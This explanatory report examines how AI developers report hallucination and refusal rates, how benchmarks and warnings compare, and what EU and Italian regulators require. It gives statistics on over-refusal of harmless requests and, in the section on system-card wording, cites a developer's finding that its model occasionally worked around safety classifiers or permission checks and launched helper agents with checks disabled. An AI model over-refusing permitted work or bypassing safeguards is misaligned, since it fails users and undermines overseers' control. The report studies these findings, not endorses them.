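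A short warning could also be more specific without including a number. OpenAI wrote in August that it had designed the new Sol to make fewer mistakes when answers depend on "dates, numbers, sources, rules, or assumptions". The older model presumably had the most trouble with these, and the list would fit under a chat box. Knowing to check the dates and sources first would help users more than knowing only that ChatGPT can be wrong.

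## Can the published rates be compared between developers and over time?

In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave 51%. Both can be right, because OpenAI was probably counting how often Astra misdescribed its own abilities, whereas Artificial Analysis asked it thousands of hard factual questions and based its rate on the ones Astra failed to answer correctly.

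### What the three largest developers measure

Two rates are comparable only if their tests used similar cases, the same denominator and equally reliable graders, and ran the models under the same conditions. Those conditions include web search, the amount of reasoning, the system prompt and the product's safeguards. The three largest developers report factual errors so differently that matching these conditions would not make their results comparable. OpenAI counts responses with an error in conversations that users had flagged, Google gives the share of short questions that a model answers correctly, and Anthropic's summary of its Claude Sonnet 5 card has only the phrase "markedly improved".

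Refusals of harmless requests come closer to a common measure, because all three developers test for them.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test requests | Legitimate requests, especially on sensitive or easily misread topics | Written prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas | "Borderline prompts" |
| What the developer measures | Helpfulness | Refusals | Ability to respond "while remaining safe" |
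| What it publishes | A chart | A rate, usually with a margin of error | The change in percentage points |
| Models it compares | GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Product safeguards | Off | Off | Card refers readers to an earlier card for its method |

A model can be unhelpful without refusing a request. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats". A model that answered a question about medication but added three paragraphs of warnings would pass a test that counts only refusals, but it might score lower in OpenAI's evaluation.

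No single measure of errors or refusals appears in all three developers' cards. Plain percentages from each developer would only partly solve this, because refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of requests, as Meta's tests of Claude showed.

### One outside test for every developer

AA-Omniscience comes closest to a common measure, because every model answers the same closed-book questions once and the same grader marks the answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. It leaves out the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis had published with the first version, which developers could have used in training. When version 1.1 came out in October, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on a new public sample and on the private questions. The scores were nearly identical, so the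 public sample gives outsiders a fair idea of the private questions.

On this version, Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54. These imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and abstains or is only partly right on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and about 22% wrong. A company that chose Claude Fable 5.1 over Gemini 4 Carbon would get nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per hundred questions of this kind. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right.

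The 51% for GPT-6 Astra comes from the first version of the test, so it can't be compared with Argon's 4%. It can be compared with the 92% that Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, because both models took the same version at maximum reasoning effort. The 92% covers only the questions that Sol failed to get right, so it doesn't mean that Sol invents nearly all its answers.

A model with a rate like Astra's could still make very few errors in everyday use. Suppose people ask a model 1,000 ordinary questions, and it answers 990 correctly, answers five wrongly and abstains on five. Its hallucination rate by this definition is 50%, but only 0.5% of its responses are wrong. AA-Omniscience questions are also far harder than most questions people ask, and the test doesn't allow web searches, which a model in ChatGPT could make. The 51% is relevant when a question is obscure and the model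 can't look up the answer.

Astra appears to have given half as many wrong answers as Sol. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra's accuracy was four points higher, so the improvement didn't come from abstaining on questions that Sol would have got right. Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from that period listed net scores of 44 and 43 for Astra at two lower effort settings. If its score at maximum effort was also about 43, Astra got roughly 62% of all the questions right and 19% wrong, while Sol got 58% right and 38% wrong.

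Two newer Claude models look worse than their predecessors on hallucination rate alone, but not on overall score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, and there were fewer of those questions because accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. The share of all questions answered wrongly rose by the same amount as accuracy, from about 22.0% to 23.8%, so the net score stayed level. Similarly, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored seven points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

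Even on this test, conditions differ between models. Artificial Analysis runs Claude with its fallback switched on, and Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions put to Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so Fable 5's score partly reflects another model's answers. Reasoning settings also have different names and meanings at different companies, so the leaderboard lists Gemini on "high" next to Claude on "max". One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades every developer's answers, including OpenAI's. For some other tests, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges from different companies to reduce bias towards a judge's own family of models. Such bias is less of a worry here because the grader compares short answers with a fixed key.

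### The same model, a different score

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all change their tests between cards. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards should "generally not be considered directly comparable" with the newest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Google DeepMind gives a similar warning about earlier Gemini cards. OpenAI also notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so the GPT-5.6 Sol in September's card may differ slightly from the one in July's.

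Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, shows how much scores can change when the models stay the same. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 and GPT-5.6 Sol 61. By 9 September it had revised the index, and the same two models scored 53 and 47, partly because it had replaced a test of command-line work on which Fable scored 91% with a harder edition on which Fable scored 52%. OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53 on the revised index, six points better than its predecessor, Sol, but it would look eight points worse to anyone who compared it with Sol's old score.

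Readers can't correct for such changes by adding the same amount to every score. When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience from its first version to version 1.1, most models' net scores fell, but Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 43 to 46. Artificial Analysis numbers its versions, but OpenAI's test of user-flagged conversations keeps the same heading from one system card to the next, so readers can't tell from the heading whether the conversations are the same.

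Anthropic published two refusal rates for Claude Fable 5 on claude.ai, 0.49% in June and 0.59% in September. The two runs used different safeguards and possibly different prompts, but chance could also explain the gap. If each run had about 36,000 responses, as the September run for Fable 5.1 seems to have had, two runs of an unchanged model on an unchanged test would differ by at least this much about one time in 15.

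The restatement affects how large the next improvement looks. Fable 5.1's rate of 0.34% is 42% lower than the September figure for Fable 5 but only 31% lower than the June figure. The September figure is the right baseline because Anthropic tested both models together. A buyer who had kept the June card would calculate the smaller improvement and could not tell which of the changes was responsible.

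OpenAI has also replaced figures within a single card. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, marked against a list of criteria, because it had misconfigured the original runs. HealthBench scores aren't failure rates, but a misconfigured run could also distort a failure rate.

| Length-adjusted score (unadjusted) | GPT-6 Astra, corrected | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
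|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 64.7 (68.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 57.7 (62.4) |
| HealthBench | 58.3 (56.9) | 57.0 (55.6) | 57.0 (58.7) |
| HealthBench Hard | 36.6 (34.2) | 33.1 (31.1) | 32.7 (34.3) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 (95.4) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.1 (95.2) |

In its change log, OpenAI gives the reason for the correction but not the old scores. A hospital that read the card in its first three weeks would need a saved copy to know how far off the figures were.

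Scores can also differ because of an adjustment for answer length, which is why the table has two sets. Long answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI subtracts points from answers of more than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. Astra leads on the standard HealthBench test with this adjustment, but the older GPT-5.6 Terra beats it by 58.7 to 56.9 without it. The adjustment is sensible, but if a competitor published unadjusted HealthBench scores, they would not be comparable with OpenAI's adjusted ones.

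### Halvings, percentage points and zeros

Readers can't judge whether an improvement matters from the relative change alone, though there is a case for publishing only the change from one model to the next because test scores depend so heavily on the test. Halving a failure rate could mean reducing it from 40% to 20%, which prevents 200 failures per 1,000 requests, or from 0.2% to 0.1%, which prevents one.

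A change in percentage points has the same weakness, and without a baseline readers can't judge whether Google's +1.1 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash is a real change. Suppose Google tested each model on 1,000 prompts. If refusals rose from 5% to 6.1%, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in four. If they rose from 0.5% to 1.6%, it would do so only about one time in 60.

If Google had also published the relative increase, readers could work out both the old and new rates. For example, if the 1.1 points were a 22% increase, the old rate would be 5% and the new one 6.1%. It is also not entirely clear which model is the baseline, because the column heading in Google DeepMind's safety table names Gemini 3.7 Flash, but a footnote on tone and instruction-following refers to Gemini 3 Flash. The footnote is probably left over from an earlier card.

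Changes from successive releases also can't be combined into a long-term trend unless the measure stays the same. Compounding OpenAI's May and August improvements on high-stakes prompts would suggest that errors had fallen by 82% since GPT-5.3 Instant. But the May figure counts claims and the August one counts responses, so 82% isn't the reduction in inaccurate claims or in responses with errors.

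A reported failure rate of zero is hard to interpret without the sample size. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a test with no failures is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. That upper limit is 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. Claude Haiku 5.5's one refusal in 300 election questions is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

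The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If a developer wrote 30 questions and made ten variants of each, and the model's result was the same for all ten variants of a question, the test would effectively have 30 cases. Zero failures would then be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 10%.

On 9 September OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment section of the Astra card, where several results were zero: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This caution is broader than the 3/*n* rule, which applies only to further cases of the same kind.

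### What a margin of error leaves out

Anthropic gives margins of error for most of its refusal rates, and Meta gives them for its calibration errors. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its jailbreak tests and says that one of Astra's worse results on images is not statistically significant. But it gives no intervals in its HealthBench table or in the launch-page table with the 4.2% hallucination rate. Google DeepMind says it expects "variation" in the five results in its safety table but gives no intervals for them.

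Readers can estimate the margin of error themselves if they know how many cases the rate is based on. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, but its hallucination rate covers only those that the model didn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.1, that leaves about 960 questions and a margin of roughly three points either way. The rate becomes less precise as models answer more questions correctly. A future model that got 90% right would leave only 300 questions, and if its hallucination rate were 50%, the margin would be almost six points.

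These margins account only for chance in which cases ended up in the test. Anthropic's margin of 0.06 points for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai applies to prompts like the ones Anthropic wrote, and requests from a hospital or a school may be quite different. The margins also don't account for mistakes in running the test. The misconfigured HealthBench runs would have had intervals about as narrow as those of the corrected runs, but around the wrong scores.

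Grader error can easily exceed the published margin. If Anthropic's grader mistook one acceptable answer in 500 for a refusal, the measured rate would rise by 0.2 points, more than three times the margin. Reports from two other organisations suggest that grader errors of this kind are plausible. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that scores rose slightly when it upgraded the graders for several of its tests in August, because the new ones were more reliable. Google DeepMind reports that staff reviewed responses flagged by its automated safety tests and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. If the same is true of refusals, some of the extra 1.1 points may come from the grader's mistakes rather than the model's.

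### What two studies of evaluation reporting found

Researchers have complained about such gaps for years. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers and researchers report test results and grouped the problems under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. Reports often omit the prompts and scoring methods needed to repeat a test. Results may be scattered across several documents or too technical for the people who have to use them. Outsiders who find a mistake may not know where to report it or whether anyone will respond.

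A literature review can show what experts object to, but not how common the problems are. Dhar and colleagues also tried to fill in a short reporting form for three models, which gives some idea of how common they are. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, they entered "N.A." for the metric on six of 11 benchmark scores and had no safety results to enter.

For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests, these were only the temperature (which controls how much a model's answers vary) and the maximum length of an answer. At least one of the required settings was missing for 96.5% of the results.

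In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside tester had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside testers supplied 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers supplied none. The real gap may be smaller because the study relied on existing databases of results, so a setting that a developer had printed in an appendix would count as missing if nobody had copied it into a database.

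Repeating a test matters because independent results often disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sample size. The share with a difference that large falls to 7.2% when the denominator is all the combinations of model and benchmark that more than one party had reported.

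For 98.2% of the combinations, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Most of these combinations involved public benchmarks, which another organisation could at least try to run. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its hallucination test, because only OpenAI has the flagged conversations.

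## What do readers take the words to mean?

On page 3 of its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model "rarely over-refused" harmless requests, and it gives the rates nearly 60 pages later. Readers who stop at the summary have to guess what "rarely" means. Most of the evidence on how people interpret such words comes from medicine, where European leaflets have used a fixed set of words to describe how common side effects are since the late 1990s.

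### Side effects in words and numbers

In 1998 the European Commission published guidelines that gave each of five frequency bands its own word.

| Word | Share of patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 |

Patients who see only the words greatly overestimate how often side effects occur. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with 120 people taking statins. Those who saw the word "common" gave an average estimate of 34.2%, while those who saw the equivalent number gave 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. A rare side effect affects at most 0.1% of patients, so the average was more than 20 times too high even among people who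 saw the number. A few very high guesses could explain much of that, since one guess of 100% among 60 readers adds 1.7 percentage points to the average.

Whether a description uses words or numbers also affects what people decide. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis, pooled seven comparisons in which people considered whether to take a medicine or stay on it. Words influenced the decision more than numbers did.

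An obvious remedy is to print the number beside the word, as European guidelines now recommend. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets …* (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2017) tested this combination on 1,003 adults in England. Each participant imagined taking a new drug that could cause either dizziness or kidney failure, and rated how likely they were to experience the side effect. When it was "common" and might affect up to 1 in 10 people, 45% thought they would probably get it, 25% thought it about as likely as not, and 27% thought it unlikely. Some of the 45% may have had good reason to think themselves sensitive to medicines, but a side effect that affects at most 1 in 10 people could not affect all of them.

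Readers understood which words meant a lower risk. The share who thought the side effect "very unlikely" to affect them rose from 27% for "uncommon" to 50% for "rare" and 72% for "very rare". They had more trouble judging the size of the risk.

*Risk communication in clinical trials* reversed the task by giving people frequencies and asking them to choose the European word. More than half called 1 in 5 "very common", as the scale does, but only 29% called 1 in 200 "uncommon" and 24% called 1 in 4,000 "rare". For those two frequencies, the most popular answer was one band too high, and 45% called 1 in 200 "common".

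Together with the statin experiment, this means that redefining the words wouldn't solve the problem. If regulators let "common" cover 1 in 200, the definition would match the way many people label numbers, but patients who read the word would still imagine about one in three. An earlier review, *What do we know about communicating risk?*, points to the unstated assumption behind such scales that an outside body can set the relationship between words and numbers.

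In earlier research cited by Webster and colleagues, people overestimated risks more when they saw a word and a number together than when they saw the number alone. Two of the experiments in the systematic review suggest that some readers understand a count, such as 3 people in 1,000, better than a percentage.

### "Rarely", "low" and "slightly" in system cards

Developers use similar words in their cards without defining them. The table compares some of these with the developers' own figures.

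| Wording | Figure | Word on the European scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "rarely over-refused" | 0% on the API, 0.34% on claude.ai | Uncommon, for claude.ai |
| Anthropic: "rare" and "very rare" cases of working around safeguards | Under 0.01% of monitored completions | Very rare, for both |
| Google DeepMind: "low unjustified refusals" | 1.1 points higher than the previous model | None, because the rate is missing |
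| Google DeepMind: safety in other languages "regressed slightly" | 5.4 points worse than the previous model | None for a change, though a 5.4% risk would be "common" |

In ordinary English, "rarely" is a fair word for a refusal rate of 0.34%, or about 1 in 300, and Anthropic never promised to follow a scale for medicines. It may also have been thinking of the API result, which was 0%. But the same summary uses "rare" for cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and "very rare" for cases in which it started helper agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic gives one figure for both, under 0.01%. "Rarely" and "rare" therefore describe rates at least 34 times apart. Readers also can't tell how much rarer the "very rare" cases were than the "rare" ones.

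Anthropic may be making its model look worse by using a word, "rarely", to describe how often it refuses. A reader who understood "rarely" the way the statin patients understood "rare" would estimate the refusal rate at 18%, more than 50 times the figure for claude.ai.

The figure for safeguard workarounds could itself mislead, because it is a rate per completion (a single model output), and an agent can produce hundreds of completions in one task. If a task took 200 completions and workarounds occurred at random, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean about a 2% chance of at least one workaround per task, which is "common" on the European scale.

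Google uses "slightly" for the largest change in its safety table. If the score is a share of responses, 54 more responses in every 1,000 failed the multilingual safety test than with the previous model. Google omits the old rate here too, so readers can't judge how big a deterioration that is. Google may have meant "slightly" to describe how serious the failures were, since its staff found that most of the losses they reviewed were false positives or not egregious, but most readers will take it to describe how many there were.

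"May" isn't on the European scale either. Leaflets use it, but with a number, as in "may affect more than 1 in 10 people". Google says Gemini "may exhibit" hallucinations but gives no number.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

The frequencies in a medicine's leaflet describe people who took the same drug at a known dose. A new patient may be older or sicker than they were, but is still taking that drug. A chatbot's error rate describes its answers to one set of questions, and each user asks different ones, so its errors could be "rare" for a cook and "common" for a lawyer.

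The units also differ, since European leaflets count patients and developers usually count responses, prompts or claims. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer once in 2,000 responses, which is "rare" on the leaflets' scale. Someone who asks it 20 questions on each of 250 working days will get two or three wrong answers a year on average, and has a 92% chance of getting at least one. The same failure is therefore "very common" when counted by user. A regulator setting a fixed vocabulary for AI would have to specify both the kind of question and the unit.

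Patients usually notice dizziness, but a chatbot user may never notice a false citation. Overestimating the risk also has different consequences. Webster and colleagues worry about the nocebo effect, in which people develop a side effect because they expect it. Expecting a chatbot to be wrong doesn't make it wrong more often. It may lead people to check more, but they may also reject correct answers.

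### Do warnings change what people do?

The usual on-screen warning that a chatbot can make mistakes has little measurable effect on whether people follow its advice. In Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, 186 medical students each diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read an argument attributed to ChatGPT for the other diagnosis. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, and those who didn't changed it 15.3% of the time.

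"Fail" is a little strong for this result. The confidence interval is wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of changing a diagnosis. The students also ignored most of the advice even without a warning, so a warning could not have made them much more cautious. And because both diagnoses were plausible, the experiment couldn't show whether the warning helped anyone avoid a mistake.

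In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested whether a reminder to verify AI advice helps people use it well. They gave 400 people difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and photographs of jars of beans to count, along with advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong. For one group, every piece of advice ended with the reminder. This group was better than the control group at following good advice and ignoring bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the jars. This may be because people can check an argument by reading it again, but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. Even on the logic questions, the reminder didn't significantly increase the share of correct final answers.

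The reminder in that experiment was also more prominent than a line under a chat box, and people saw it only a few times. Bo and colleagues caution that a permanent warning may stop working as users learn to ignore it.

More specific warnings look more promising. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), people answered questions with the help of a system that sometimes hallucinated. When the hallucinations were at their worst, those who saw tailored warnings got 81% of the answers right, compared with 56% for those who saw none. When there were no hallucinations, both groups got everything right, so the warnings didn't put people off correct answers. Tailoring warnings in a real product is harder because it requires a way to identify which answers are doubtful.

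Developers could avoid that difficulty by telling users which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people detect errors in three domains, although the evidence comes from very few studies. OpenAI's separate tests on medical, legal and financial prompts could supply part of such a description.

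Blanchard and colleagues also point out that researchers usually measure whether people rely on an answer, and seldom whether they doubt or check it. A warning can affect one of these and leave the others unchanged. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, assigned 500 people to see either a standard warning or a series of cards that explained particular risks of using chatbots for health information. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard warning and 2.73 with the cards, and cards specific to health lowered trust more than general ones. But people who read the cards felt no more confident about when to use a chatbot.

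Zhou and colleagues had no group without a warning, so their experiment can't show whether the standard line has any effect. They measured attitudes, and someone who reports less trust may still accept a wrong answer.

### Do percentages do better?

In the largest experiment so far, percentages did no better than words, though the experiment tested the model's confidence in a single answer, not a published error rate. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of an answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a confidence label ("high" or "low"), some a percentage (85% or 30%), and others a different signal or none.

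People rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones, at 3.77 against 3.62 out of 5. The gap didn't differ significantly between confidence given in percentages and in words, even though the percentages, 85% and 30%, were far apart. The design may have limited the effect, because each person saw only one answer and couldn't compare it with another. It also couldn't show whether a reliable signal helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, because answers were assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether they were correct.

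Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users about what such a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A developer that printed "97% accurate" under the chat box could confuse readers in the same way unless it explained what it had counted.

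Users are unlikely to work out the error rate from experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed difficult reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for a particular answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the assistant 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 38% of the time if it was always right and 48% of the time if it was always wrong.

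People who ask a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement rarely get such quick feedback. A published error rate could supply some of the missing information, but none of these experiments gave participants one. A direct test would show one group "AI can make mistakes" and another "in our tests, 3 in 100 answers to medical questions contained an error", then count how many wrong answers each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected.

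## What do laws require, and what wording have regulators acted against?

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to tell the organisations that use their AI systems how accurate those systems are, and by which metrics. The requirement does not cover ordinary chatbots. Consumer-protection authorities have objected to a vague warning in Italy and to precise percentages in the United States.

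### Accuracy levels for high-risk systems

The Act's duty to state accuracy applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mostly on what a system is for. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered. AI in products already covered by EU safety law can also count as high-risk. A company that sells employers a tool for screening job applications would therefore have to state the tool's accuracy, even if it ran on the same language model as an exempt chatbot.

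The provider, which puts the system on the market, must give instructions for use to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 13*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires these instructions to include "the level of accuracy, including its metrics" and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that level. "When appropriate", they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

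The accuracy level has to be one that the provider has tested "and which can be expected". Most system cards offer less than that. OpenAI tells readers that its hallucination results don't reflect how often errors occur in everyday use, without saying how often they do. The provider of a high-risk system probably couldn't do the same, because its customer needs to know what accuracy to expect. If the provider had tested a screening tool only on applications for office jobs and a hospital wanted to use it to hire nurses, the change of occupation would be a foreseeable circumstance worth a warning.

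Article 13 doesn't prescribe a metric, and a badly chosen one can make a useless product look good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 job applicants are suitable. A tool that rejects everyone is right about 900 people, so it is 90% accurate. A tool that finds 80 of the suitable applicants but also lets through 120 unsuitable ones is right about 860 people, so it is only 86% accurate, even though employers would prefer it. Article 13 also requires the information to be "complete, correct and clear". That might be enough for a regulator to object to the 90% figure, but a provider can't tell from the article which rates to give instead.

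CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a policy paper on these accuracy and transparency rules, argues that general criteria are "inherently difficult" to write because the Act covers so many techniques and uses. CERRE proposes agreeing on the main categories of information for all high-risk systems, so that instructions at least have the same structure across fields.

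Article 13 doesn't mention refusals. If a screening tool refused to assess anyone who had worked for an arms manufacturer, those refusals wouldn't count as inaccurate assessments, so its measured accuracy could still be very high. The provider would have to disclose these refusals under the broader heading of "limitations of performance", but it wouldn't have to give a rate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the law's publication to 24 July and its entry into force to 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms, and systems inside regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

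### What developers of general-purpose models must document

A company that builds a screening tool on someone else's model needs to know how reliable that model is. The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), a voluntary code of practice, explains how to meet them. Signatories promise to keep each model's documentation up to date and to give the relevant parts to downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own products) and to the EU's AI Office on request.

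The code's template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, has no field for accuracy, errors, fabrications or refusals, although it is very exact about other things.

| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (a measure of model size) | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Energy used for training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Not included |
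| Amount of training, testing and validation data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Not included |
| Intended or restricted uses | About 200 words | About 200 words | About 200 words |
| Error, fabrication or refusal rate | No field | No field | No field |

Two models with the same design, size and training process could have nearly identical forms even if one made ten times as many mistakes. The parts of the form most closely related to error rates are the questions about testing data and a list of optional extras, such as evaluation code, that the developer makes available. The AI Office could therefore learn how much data a developer had tested its model on without learning how well the model performed.

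A developer fills in the field for intended uses from its terms and conditions, sales materials and technical documentation, which works only if they are consistent. A company that advertised an assistant for office work but called it "for entertainment purposes only" in its terms would have to contradict one of its own documents.

No part of the form is meant for the public. Downstream providers get their items without asking, but the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Confidentiality and trade-secret rules apply to whatever it receives. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, developers complete the form for each version of a model and keep it available for ten years. These records could be very useful to a regulator investigating an old product.

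The form is a minimum. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office can request additional information that it or a national authority needs, for example to check a high-risk system built on another company's model. Downstream providers can also ask for "other necessary information". The maker of the screening tool could ask how often the model invents qualifications when it summarises a CV, though it might have to argue that the answer is necessary. The Act sets further documentation duties for models that pose what it calls systemic risk, which the code covers in its safety and security chapter.

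A developer has a sensible reason to leave error rates off a general form, since it doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to summarise CVs or write jokes, and the customer can test it on the real task. But then a hundred companies building similar tools would each have to run similar tests, and the smallest probably wouldn't do it well. OpenAI already tests its models separately on medical, legal and financial prompts. With very little extra work, it could pass such results on to its paying customers.

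### What was wrong with "AI-generated, for reference only"

The AI Act would not have required DeepSeek to warn its users about hallucinations, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*. Italy's competition authority (AGCM) relied on consumer law instead. It tried to notify the Chinese company of an investigation on 2 April 2025, got no reply, and published the notice in its bulletin that June, according to DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the commitments the company later filed.

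*Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025), from Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, records an objection by the competition authority, AGCM, to the notice in DeepSeek's chat window, "AI-generated, for reference only". AGCM objected that the wording was generic and that no other notice in the window mentioned hallucinations. The phrase doesn't tell users that an answer may be false. It could even suggest the opposite, since people consult reference books because they expect them to be right.

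The line was also in English, even for people who wrote to the chatbot in Italian. DeepSeek mentioned errors in its terms of use, but these too were only in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find the link. According to BDK Advokati, the homepage, registration page and login page had no warning.

AGCM considered the risk of hallucinations essential information because consumers who weren't told about it might believe DeepSeek's answers were fully reliable. They might then choose DeepSeek over a competitor for that reason and rely on it for decisions about health, money or legal problems. It didn't matter that DeepSeek was free. In its notice about another chatbot, Nova AI, AGCM cited Italian judgments that consumer law also protects people who pay nothing.

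DeepSeek replied that hallucinations were an industry-wide problem that nobody had found a way to eliminate. It also thought it had warned people sufficiently, because answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine carried a second notice. That notice, "This response is AI generated, for reference only", has the same weakness as the first.

AGCM (2025) closed the case on 16 December without deciding who was right. It accepted commitments from DeepSeek and made them binding. AGCM compared the old warning with the new one and singled out two words in the new text: "always", in the instruction to check answers, and "inaccuracies", in the statement of what answers may contain.

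### Three sets of promises without an error rate

AGCM closed a case against the French company Mistral in February 2026. On 30 April it announced the outcomes of three cases, including this one and one against the Turkish company behind Nova AI. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) describes all three outcomes as commitments without a finding of infringement.

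| | DeepSeek | Mistral (Le Chat) | Nova AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent Italian warning in the chat | Always verify answers, which may contain inaccuracies | Le Chat can make mistakes; check the answers | Warning about hallucinations, with a link |
| Before registration or purchase | Same warning beside the sign-up button | Links to the terms at sign-up, at login and in app stores | Warning that content may be unreliable |
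| Other promises | Terms in Italian; extra warning on medical, legal and financial answers; fewer hallucinations | Terms and whole website in Italian; longer passage on inaccuracy | Explanation that it only gives access to other companies' chatbots |
| Error rate | None | None | None announced |

DeepSeek's filing comes closest to giving a number. The company describes how it filters training data, penalises invented answers during training and gives the model access to web search, and it predicts a "significant" reduction in the hallucination rate, but it gives neither the current rate nor a target. Some of the measures were not new. For example, DeepSeek says it had already added the search button.

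AGCM particularly praised this part of the package. It understood DeepSeek to be promising fewer hallucinations on average "in absolute value", but no one had recorded a starting point against which to measure the reduction. DeepSeek had to complete the measures within 90 days and report to AGCM within 120. If it breaks the commitments, it faces a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million, and repeated breaches can lead to a suspension of its business for up to 30 days. Proving that DeepSeek had failed to reduce its hallucinations would be much harder than checking whether the banner is there, because AGCM would need the old model, the new model and a test that both sides accepted.

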